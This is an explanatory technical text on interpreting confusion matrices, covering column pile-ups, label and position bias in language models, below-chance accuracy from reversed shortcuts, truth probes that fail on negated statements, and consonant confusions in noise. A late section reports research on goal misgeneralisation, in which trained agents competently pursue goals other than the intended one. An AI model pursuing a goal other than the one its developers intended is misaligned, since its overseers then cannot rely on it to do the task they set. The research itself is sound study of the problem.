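One explanation for the pile-up is that the network falls back on the answer it would give without seeing the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this answer the optimal constant solution. It is the single output f that minimises the average training loss:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

Here y_i is the correct label of training item i, N is the number of items, and L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, f* is the set of class frequencies in the training data. If 60% of the training pictures were cats, a network that had fully reverted would give "cat" a probability of 60% for every input, and so would always answer "cat".

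Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a set of weights and adds constants called biases. The proposed mechanism is that signals from training inputs line up well with the weights, while signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so less of the signal survives each multiplication. By the last layers, the biases outweigh what is left, and the output no longer depends much on the input.

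Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated handwritten digits and on noisy photographs. The signal in the later layers shrank as the distortion grew. They also calculated the output that the biases alone would produce from a late layer onwards, and it came close to the class frequencies in the training data. For a simplified type of deep network, they proved that inputs outside a narrow set of directions can lose most of their signal.

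They then tested the idea more widely on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unfamiliar the test inputs were by training a simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the constant. The Amazon reviews dataset probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers kept only the reviews by new users that the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less confident about items they get wrong.

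Stronger support comes from an experiment that changed the best constant answer. Researchers trained a model to predict the reward for each possible answer to a ten-class problem: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Without seeing the input, the expected reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is best. This model abstained more often as the images got noisier, while an ordinary classifier with the same options almost never abstained. The loss function therefore affected which column filled, as it should if reversion causes the pile-up.

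### Resemblance between the distortion and a class

The distortion may also resemble something the network has learned to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks might treat noise as part of an object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. The noise in a picture of a car would then count as evidence for "bottle" in the network's classification.

Kang and colleagues found a case like this among the exceptions to their hypothesis. They trained a model to estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, as they expected, but speckling the faces with impulse noise raised the estimates and strengthened the internal signal instead of weakening it. They suspect the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Images designed to fool a digit classifier also strengthened the signal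 and moved the outputs away from the constant.

A full column fits both explanations, even when all training classes are equally common and the constant gives them nearly the same probability, because a classifier reports only its most probable label, however small the lead. Suppose that a network gives "bottle" a probability of 6.5% and each of 15 other classes about 6.23%, whatever the image. Its output is about as uncertain as it can be, with an entropy of 4.00 bits, yet every image gets the label "bottle" and the prediction entropy is 0. The predictions stay in one column as long as the lead is larger than the small differences that the images still make to the output, and spread out otherwise.

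Separating the explanations therefore requires data that the confusion matrix leaves out.

| Measurement | If the network reverts to a constant | If the distortion resembles a class |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities for a single image | Close to the training frequencies | Concentrated on the favoured class |
| Strength of the internal signal | Weaker than for normal images | As strong or stronger |
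| Favoured class under different distortions | The same | Depends on the distortion |
| Favoured class from the biases alone | The same as for the distorted images | Often different |

For uniform noise, the evidence favours the explanation that the images resemble the chosen class over the explanation that the network reverts to the training frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for nearly all images with strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, which randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture. Reversion would give the same label in both cases. That label should have been "dog", because ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size and the researchers calculated the probability of each everyday class by adding up those of its ImageNet classes, of which "dog" had more than a hundred. This fits the result for phase noise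 but not the one for uniform noise.

The networks' output probabilities are further evidence against reversion, which would make them steadily more even as the distortion grew. They generally did become more even, but under uniform noise and under a distortion that displaces parts of the picture, all three networks' probabilities became less even again at some of the higher levels.

AlexNet's tendency to predict "bottle" and VGG-16's tendency to predict "dog" are weaker evidence, because each network has its own biases and could default to a different label when the classes are nearly tied. A direct test would measure the internal signal on the same noisy images. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, the signal shrank, so noise does not have the same effect on every network.

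At the most extreme levels of distortion, a column can fill because the images are nearly identical, so neither explanation is needed. A photograph at 1% contrast is almost uniformly grey, whatever it shows, and a network will tend to give such images the same label. Moderate distortions are more informative, particularly those at which people can still recognise the objects.

### Labels that name the style of a picture

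Sometimes the resemblance is easy to see. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) built ImageNet-D, a test set of pictures of 164 kinds of object in six styles. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and recorded which labels it predicted most often.

| Style | Error rate | Typical wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 40.1% | No systematic pattern |
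| Paintings | 65.1% | "Comic book" |
| Clipart | 76.0% | "Comic book" |
| Sketches | 82.0% | "Envelope" |
| Infographics | 89.6% | "Website" |
| Quick doodles | 99.2% | Unrelated classes |

Rusak and colleagues say that the classifier predicts the domain (the style of picture) instead of the object. The labels are wrong for the task, but clipart does look like a page from a comic book. If the classifier were defaulting to a single label, the favoured label would not change with the style. A confusion matrix that pooled all six styles would have several partly full columns but would not show why. A separate matrix for each style would link each label to the style that causes it. A shared feature of the test items can also fill a column in text tasks, as in HANS, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

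The matrix also needs columns for labels that do not occur in the test set. The ResNet-50 predicted ImageNet classes with no counterpart among the 164 test classes in 74.6% of its predictions on infographics and 76.1% on doodles. A matrix with only the test classes would omit these predictions and could hide the pile-up completely.

These results are compatible with the evidence for reversion. Kang and colleagues, who also used sketches, found that a network's output probabilities moved closer to the training frequencies. They measured all the probabilities, whereas Rusak and colleagues counted only the top label. A network can be less confident about sketches on average and still give "envelope" the highest probability.

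A pile-up can interfere with attempts to adapt a model to new data. Rusak and colleagues adapted networks to each new image style by training each network on its own predictions. This lowered the ResNet-50's error on clipart from 76.0% to 63.6%, but it raised the error of a much larger network, EfficientNet-L2, on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. The researchers suspect that the predictions on infographics were too poor to learn from. If most of those predictions were the same wrong label, further training would reinforce it.

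### Language models that favour a label

A language model can classify text when prompted for a label, often with a few labelled examples in the prompt. Its answer is the label word it gives the highest probability. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied this use of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When a small version of GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative, just reordering the four examples in the prompt could change its accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

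They traced these swings to GPT-3's tendency to predict labels that were common among the examples, came near the end of the prompt, or were common words in its original training text. After three positive examples and a final negative one, it called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, so the last example had more influence than the three before it. On a balanced set of texts about 14 topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

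Zhao and colleagues measured this preference by replacing the review with "N/A", which contains nothing to classify. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. This preference is specific to the prompt and would change with a different set of examples. To correct for it, they divided each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and chose the label with the highest result. They averaged over three such inputs because any one of them might have associations of its own.

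The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, so the model had often extracted more information than its answers showed. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a probability above 50% of being positive, including many negative ones. Moving the cut-off to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%. A confusion matrix of the original answers would have had too many reviews in the "positive" column and low mutual information, although the probabilities separated the two classes well. An analyst should therefore check the output probabilities, if they are available, before concluding that a model can no longer distinguish the classes.

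### Answer letters and positions

In a multiple-choice test, the classes are the letters A to D, which have no meaning of their own. So if the correct answers are spread evenly, any large excess in one column must come from the format. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 250 correct answers at each letter. The letter chosen most often differed between the two models below.

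| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 22.5% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 19.6% |

Moving every correct answer to one letter has a large effect on accuracy. For llama-30B, accuracy was 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with all correct answers at A and 41.2% with all at D. This is a label shift that leaves the confusion matrix with a single row, so accuracy is the share of that row in the correct column.

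A model that favors A may be biased toward the letter or toward the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues measured how much gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with the original letters, 5.1 when they scrambled the letters so that the first option might be C, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer. This model's bias was therefore mainly toward letters. Other models, including llama-30B, still had a marked bias without letters, so position matters too.

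Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so Zheng and colleagues corrected the probabilities instead. They assumed that the probability of choosing a letter is proportional to the model's overall bias toward that letter times the probability it would give the option's content without that bias. They estimated the bias by asking a small share of the questions several times with the options rotated, then divided it out of the probabilities for the other questions. Zhao and colleagues' correction has the same form but estimates the bias from an input with no content.

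Later models show the same effect, mostly in a milder form. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on all of MMLU with the correct answer fixed at each letter in turn. The table gives the gap between the best and worst letters in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
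| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model did have more bias than the rest, but the bias in direct answers did not follow model size closely. Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had about the same gap as Qwen3-32B. Asking the model to reason before answering had a more consistent effect, and models that produce long chains of reasoning by default had almost no bias. The examples in the prompt could make the bias much worse, as they could for GPT-3.

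In other languages, large gaps remained even with step-by-step reasoning. The gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. Gaps of one or two points mean little here, because each language had only 1,425 questions and the highest and lowest of four scores almost always differ, even without a bias.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests the cause more directly in reward models. These models score answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. The paper identifies directions in a model's internal activity that encode the position of the chosen answer, and removes them. In the model DeBERTa, this reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points on a set of mathematics questions. In the small Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the standard deviation fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, so the removed directions explain little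 of its bias.

Counting how often a model picks each option can mislead when some options are correct more often than others. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about scientific literature answered 50 multiple-choice questions with 84% accuracy, choosing A and B 8 times each, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its developers assumed that the correct answers were spread roughly evenly and concluded that the system favoured D. They then asked each question with the options in three different orders and took a majority vote. Four answers changed, and accuracy rose to 92%.

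But the system still chose D 20 times and got only four answers wrong in total, so at least 16 of the correct answers must have been D. An even key would have had 12 or 13. Much of the apparent preference for D therefore came from the answer key. Although all four changes were corrections, four is also too few to rule out luck, since a fair coin tossed four times would land the same way every time about one time in eight.

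*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) combines two tests on questions from the American law school entrance exam. It compares each model's accuracy on the same questions before and after shuffling the options, and it compares how often the model picks each letter with an even spread. The accuracy comparison alone could fail to reveal a preference for D, because the preference would lower accuracy by about the same amount in both versions if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters in each.

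## Swapped classes and accuracy below chance

On a test with two equally frequent classes, a model that guesses without regard to the true class will be right about half the time. Some models do reliably worse, which guessing cannot explain. If a model is right only 30% of the time, reversing its answers would make them right 70% of the time. Its predictions therefore depend on the true class, but it attaches the wrong labels.

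The dependence can also come from features that don't define the task, such as the background. A model that uses only the background can score below chance if that background now tends to appear with the other class.

### Testing whether accuracy is below chance

The binomial test gives the probability that a guessing model would do at least as badly as the real one. For n items, k correct answers and a chance level of c, it is

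P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With two balanced classes and 100 items, a score of 35 has a p-value of 0.0018, and 41 is the highest score that is significantly below chance at the 5% level. An analyst who would have found a high score equally interesting should double the p-value.

When the classes are unbalanced, a model with no information about them can score below 50%. A spam filter that flags everything classifies only 10% of the thousand messages in the first section correctly. The right baseline is p_e from Cohen's kappa, which is also 10% here, so the filter performs at chance. Accuracy below p_e corresponds to a negative kappa, and the permutation test can show whether it is significant by counting the shuffles with accuracy at least as low.

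With many classes, chance accuracy is so low that a model can fall only slightly below it. Even a model that gets every item wrong needs 29 test items to be significantly below chance with ten classes, and 2,995 with a thousand. Accuracy below chance is also weaker evidence that predictions carry information about the true class when there are more than two classes. A ten-class model that is always wrong, but spreads its predictions evenly over the other nine classes, has only 0.15 bits of mutual information out of a possible 3.3.

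Clinicians use the same reasoning to detect feigned impairment. In a forced-choice test, an examiner might show 50 pictures to a patient who reports severe memory loss, then show each one again beside a new picture and ask which is familiar. A patient who remembers nothing should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 15 right (p = 0.003) has probably recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chosen the others. Many people who feign a deficit score at or above chance, so such a score does not rule out feigning. A classifier's below-chance score is not evidence of intent, because ordinary training can produce a reversed rule.

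### A shortcut whose link to the label reverses

Suppose a two-class model always follows a shortcut, and the shortcut points to the correct label with probability q. The model is right exactly when the shortcut is, so its accuracy is q. If q is the same for both classes, the normalised confusion matrix is

| True class | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | 1 − q |
| 2 | 1 − q | q |

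If q is 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing, accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. With balanced classes, the mutual information is 0.53 bits in both cases, because swapping q and 1 − q only swaps the columns of the confusion matrix. If the shortcut becomes unrelated to the label, q is 0.5 and the mutual information is zero.

A model may also follow the shortcut on only a share s of the items and use the true feature, with accuracy a, on the rest. If the two kinds of item are otherwise alike, its accuracy is

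s·q + (1 − s)·a

With a = 0.9 and q = 0.1, accuracy falls below 50% only if the model follows the shortcut on more than half of the items. A model that followed it on 40% of them would score 58%, so an above-chance score does not rule out a reversed shortcut.

Suppose each of K classes has its own background in training, and the backgrounds are then reassigned so that each class appears on another's. A model that classifies by background will give every example of a class the same wrong label. Its confusion matrix is the correct one with the columns permuted, so its accuracy is zero, but the mutual information between true and predicted labels is still the full log₂ K bits.

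When the backgrounds of K classes are reassigned at random, one class on average keeps its own, so the expected accuracy is 1/K, the same as for guessing. With four classes, nine of the 24 possible reassignments give zero accuracy, eight give 25% (including the one in Matrix C), six give 50% and one changes nothing. Below-chance accuracy is therefore a less dependable sign of a reassigned shortcut with many classes than with two, and an analyst has to look for large counts off the diagonal.

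In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) built a ten-class example by placing black silhouettes of handwritten digits on photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds. For testing, Hidayat reassigned these sets among the digits. When each digit had only a few backgrounds, a small network called LeNet almost always predicted the digit that had appeared on that background in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, a larger network, WRN-16-1, scored 13.0%, slightly above chance, although LeNet could reach about 94% when trained on the digits alone.

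The reassignment evidently left some digits with their own backgrounds. When Hidayat averaged the outputs of eight LeNets trained with eight backgrounds per digit, 88.4% of the answers were correct and 16.3% matched the background. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have matched both the digit and the background. A network that relied entirely on the background could therefore score above zero.

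### When a model learns the shortcut

A predictive shortcut in the training data does not always cause errors. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) analyses the simplest case, a two-class model with two inputs. One input is a true signal that agrees with the label equally often in every dataset. The other is a shortcut whose agreement with the label varies between datasets. The model adds the weighted inputs and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Training uses logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

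Each input is either +1 or −1, so when the two disagree, the prediction matches the one with the larger weight. The model can therefore give the shortcut some weight and still always match the true signal, as long as the true signal has the larger weight.

Li proves that if the true signal gives the label perfectly, a shortcut that is right more often than not in training, but not always, receives a positive weight smaller than the true signal's. The model then makes no errors on any test set, even one in which the shortcut is reversed, although it is less confident there.

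If the true signal is noisy, the model follows the shortcut completely once the shortcut is right more often in training. Whether this does harm depends on the test data. In one of Li's simulations, the true signal was right 77.5% of the time in training and the shortcut 90%.

| Test set | Accuracy of the true signal | Accuracy of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut weaker than in training | 77.5% | 85% |
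| Shortcut reversed | 77.5% | 35% |

On the first test set, a model that has learned the shortcut does better than one that uses the true signal. On the second, it follows the same rule but does worse than chance. In general, the shortcut does worse than the true signal when it agrees with the label less often, and worse than chance when it agrees less than half of the time.

The analysis assumes that both inputs are equally easy to use, which is often false for a neural network. In Hidayat's training data, the background predicted the digit perfectly however many backgrounds there were, so by Li's criterion a network should always have relied on the background. But with 32 backgrounds per digit, a single LeNet scored above 90% after the reassignment, presumably because learning ten digits was easier than memorising 320 photographs.

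### Colored MNIST

The best-known demonstration of below-chance accuracy is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made from a standard collection of handwritten digits for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so a classifier that recognised every digit would score 75%. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the final label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

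A network that followed colour alone would average 85% accuracy across the two training sets and score 10% in testing. The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network relied mainly on colour, as Li's criterion would predict, because colour predicted the training labels better than digit shape did. Its training accuracy was slightly higher than any rule based on colour and digit shape could be expected to reach, so it had probably also memorised some of the flipped labels. Reversing its answers on the test set would give 82.9% accuracy, which is higher than a perfect digit classifier could achieve. The information in its predictions comes largely from colour, so below-chance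 accuracy is not evidence that the network can recognise the digits.

The paper proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as a remedy. IRM penalises features if the best way to use them differs between the training sets, as it does for colour here. Its success on Colored MNIST depends on careful tuning. According to the appendix to *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a rival method, IRM's settings came from a random search over 50 trials. An independent programmer's *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* reached a test accuracy above 60%, but training was unstable. When the penalty was too strong, the network gave the same output for every image and its accuracy stayed at 50% everywhere. The confusion matrix would then have had a single full column instead of swapped classes.

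IRM also ran into problems when the design changed. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to a related dataset with two colours per label. It tried four training sets with a fixed colour for each label, and two in which the colours of each label appeared in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, while a model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM can deteriorate sharply when the link between shortcut and label is strong. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can generalise worse than ordinary training even on simple problems of this kind. These results cast doubt on IRM as a remedy, but not on the demonstration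 that ordinary training can produce a reversed classifier.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Similar reversals occur when researchers try to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. They feed the model true and false statements, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "true" or "false" from the activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction in activation space.

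Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were small nonlinear neural networks that took activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b as input. About half of the statements in each negated set were true.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
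|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 55.5% |

Five of the six results on negated statements are below 50%. The negated companies set had 550 statements, so 43.1% means 237 correct answers. If exactly half of the statements were true, a probe that guessed at random would get 237 or fewer right with probability of about 0.0007. For the 46.0% in the row below, the probability is about 0.03, which is weak evidence when there are six results to choose from.

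A probe that ignored "not" entirely would get a negated fact right whenever it got the original wrong, so its accuracy would be about 17 to 19%. The actual accuracies lie between this and chance, which suggests a partial reversal. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative version of each test statement to the training data, along with negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy rose above chance in every case but never exceeded 63%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not more widely.

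Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest one such feature, the close association between two things. "Paris" and "France" are associated whether or not a sentence denies the connection, so the association indicates truth in "The city of Paris is in France" and falsehood in "The city of Paris is not in France". The probability that a language model assigns to a text behaves in the same way. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between this probability and truth was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

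They also found that the pattern changes from layer to layer. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true statements about cities differed from false ones in one direction, while true negated statements differed from false negated ones in the opposite direction. In later layers the two directions became roughly perpendicular, and they eventually aligned. Training a probe on both kinds of statement improved its generalisation, as expected if affirmative statements alone don't determine whether a probe learns association or truth.

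Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put this explanation into a formula. They approximate the activation for a statement as

μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G separates true from false in the same way for affirmative and negated statements, while the separation along t_P reverses when the statement is negated.

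True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. Training a probe only on affirmative statements does not favor t_G over t_P. If the probe responds more to t_P, it misclassifies most negated statements, and if it responds equally to both, the effects cancel and its accuracy on them is at chance. Bürger and colleagues found that classifying by t_P alone gave high accuracy on affirmative statements and close to zero on negated ones. Their method, which learns the two directions separately, reached 94% on simple statements.

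Whether a probe reverses or falls to chance depends in large part on its layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. Probes trained on affirmative statements scored near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 but scored well on them in the middle layers.

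At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, where a probe trained on affirmative statements did not accurately separate true negated statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that this earlier result reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

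The choice of language model may also matter more than the choice of probe, a hypothesis that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests. The paper counts a probe as successful on negated statements if its AUROC exceeds 0.5. Probes with AUROCs of 0.5 and 0.05 therefore both count as failures, although the second separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with its answers reversed.

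A reversal does not prove that the language model represents truth, either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of city statements, without a language model. One classifier memorised which city-country pairs were labelled "true" and scored 35% on the negated versions, where every label had flipped. A simpler classifier that could not memorise the pairs scored 47%. Researchers therefore need a text-only baseline before they attribute a probe's reversal to the model's activations.

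Reversal has causes other than negation. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on a special type of lying, called "expectation-inverted", had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each of them, so there was a direction that worked generally. Other probes lose their accuracy. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its average accuracy on eight other datasets was close to 50%. An average near 50% can also hide a reversal if accuracy is above chance on some datasets and below chance on others.

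### Lost capabilities and wrong goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction for agents, which are systems that take a series of actions in an environment. An agent can fail in a new environment in two ways. In a capability failure, it no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it acts competently but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

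Their main example is the video game CoinRun, in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contains the closest parallel to a reversed shortcut. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent still followed it and scored far below an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and achieved nothing. The partner's route was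 a shortcut whose link to the reward had reversed, and the score below random corresponds to accuracy below chance.

Shah and colleagues extend the idea to image classifiers. In their terms, a network that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture has the misgeneralised goal of detecting snow. Their definition requires only that the network's behaviour fits another task and that it still has the capabilities for the intended one, meaning that a little further training would enable it to do that task well. The network doesn't have to want anything or represent a goal internally.

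A confusion matrix cannot establish the second condition. Reversing the answers of the Colored MNIST network would make most of them correct, but the improvement would come only from making better use of colour. To find out whether the network could also recognise digits, an analyst would have to retrain it briefly on images with random colours and see how quickly it learned.

Langosco and colleagues say the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, the usual way of training classifiers. An agent's route shows its competence and its apparent goal separately, because an agent can avoid every obstacle on its way to the wrong place, but a classifier gives only a single label for each input. The researchers tested a formal version of this idea in a small grid world by comparing how well a goal and a fixed set of reactions explained each route. Their method put the probability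 of goal-directed behaviour at 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and at 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost.

A classifier that reverses every label makes one error per item, and any further damage depends on how people or other systems use its answers. An agent's actions, by contrast, change its situation, so its remaining skills can make things progressively worse. The agent in the sphere experiment could also observe its reward falling, which was evidence that the partner was wrong. An ordinary classifier gets no feedback during a test, so it can't correct itself this way.

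## Inferring the features a model uses from the classes it confuses

In Colored MNIST and the experiments with negated statements, researchers knew which shortcut to look for. Often nobody knows in advance, and the first clue has to come from the confusion matrix. If a model confuses two classes, the features it still detects are probably similar in both. An analyst can therefore look for what the classes confused by a failing model have in common.

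### Consonants in noise

Researchers first inferred features from confusions by studying people. Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, had five women take turns reading out syllables such as "pa" and "za" while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. They tested 16 consonants under 17 listening conditions and collected 4,000 responses in each condition. Six conditions varied the level of the speech relative to background noise, and the rest removed high or low frequencies.

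At −12 dB, where the speech had about a sixteenth of the power of the noise, listeners identified 1,080 syllables correctly (27%, against a chance level of 6.25%). Their errors clustered within groups of syllables. In 256 responses to "pa", they wrote "pa" 51 times, "ta" 53 times and "ka" 65 times. "Ma" and "na" formed another group, with 84% of responses to either syllable being "ma" or "na".

At −18 dB the blocks had almost disappeared. Listeners got only 313 syllables right (7.8%), and every cell in the row for "pa" held between 7 and 27 responses. The mutual information was 0.061 bits out of a possible 4. Miller and Nicely considered their samples large enough to ignore the upward bias in this measure, but by the usual approximation the bias here is 0.041 bits, two-thirds of the measured value.

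### Merging classes that share a feature

To find out what listeners could still hear, Miller and Nicely grouped the consonants by five features of how people produce them:

- voicing, or whether the vocal cords vibrate, as they do for b but not for p
- nasality, which sets m and n apart
- affrication, the hiss of air in sounds such as f and z
- duration, which separates the long sounds s, sh, z and zh from the rest
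- place, or whether the mouth narrows at the front, middle or back.

They then merged consonants with the same value of a feature and measured the information left in the smaller matrix. The calculation is easiest to follow in a side experiment with six consonants at −12 dB.

| Spoken | b | d | g | p | t | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 217 | 45 | 26 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| d | 47 | 200 | 117 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
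| g | 45 | 147 | 94 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| p | 14 | 10 | 2 | 117 | 58 | 115 |
| t | 8 | 4 | 6 | 74 | 101 | 103 |
| k | 5 | 8 | 4 | 105 | 109 | 153 |

Only 882 of the 2,000 responses are correct. Merging b, d and g into one class and p, t and k into another gives a table for voicing.

| Spoken | Heard as b, d or g | Heard as p, t or k |
|---|---|---|
| b, d or g | 938 | 66 |
| p, t or k | 61 | 935 |

When the consonants are merged by voicing (p, t and k in one class, b, d and g in the other), 1,873 responses (94%) are correct, and the mutual information is 0.66 bits out of a possible 1. When they are merged by place instead (p with b, t with d, and k with g), only 929 responses (46%) are correct, compared with about a third from guessing, and the mutual information is 0.09 bits out of a possible 1.58. Listeners could usually hear whether the vocal cords were vibrating, but could barely tell where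 the mouth narrowed.

Merging classes never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so a rise in accuracy isn't evidence that a grouping matters. The share of the available information that is retained is a fairer measure. The table below gives this share for three conditions of the main experiment in which listeners were about equally accurate.

| | Noise at −12 dB | Only 200–300 Hz | Only 3,000–5,000 Hz |
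|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 1,080 | 1,059 | 1,087 |
| Total information | 0.96 bits | 1.16 bits | 0.62 bits |
| Voicing | 52% | 63% | 5% |
| Nasality | 49% | 68% | 4% |
| Affrication | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| Duration | 11% | 5% | 29% |
| Place | 4% | 2% | 9% |

Noise and the loss of high frequencies left voicing and nasality fairly clear, so listeners confused consonants within the groups those features define. Removing the low frequencies scattered errors across the matrix, and Miller and Nicely saw little chance of predicting them. Some structure still remained. When listeners heard only 3,000–5,000 Hz, they identified z as s 59 times and as z only 41 times, which fits with duration partly surviving the filtering.

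Merging classes can also reveal a signal in a matrix that looks flat, because it pools weak evidence from many cells. At −18 dB, listeners got the voicing right in 2,286 of 4,000 responses, compared with about 2,031 expected from guessing. The estimated information about voicing was 0.021 bits, and the bias in that estimate is only 0.0002 bits for a two-by-two table of this size.

Miller and Nicely then tested their explanation. If removing the frequencies above 1,000 Hz makes place and duration inaudible, speech that lacks these distinctions should sound normal through the same filter. They rewrote texts so that five consonants replaced all 16, with t standing for p, t and k, for example. The texts sounded like a strong dialect or a speech defect when read aloud over a good system, but the same as ordinary speech through the filter.

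However, the features overlap. All nasal consonants are voiced, so a listener who hears that a sound is nasal also knows that it is voiced. With perfect hearing, the information for the five features would add up to 4.89 bits, although the consonants carry only 4. Merging an image classifier's classes by typical background and then by typical colour creates the same problem if the green backgrounds are mostly grass.

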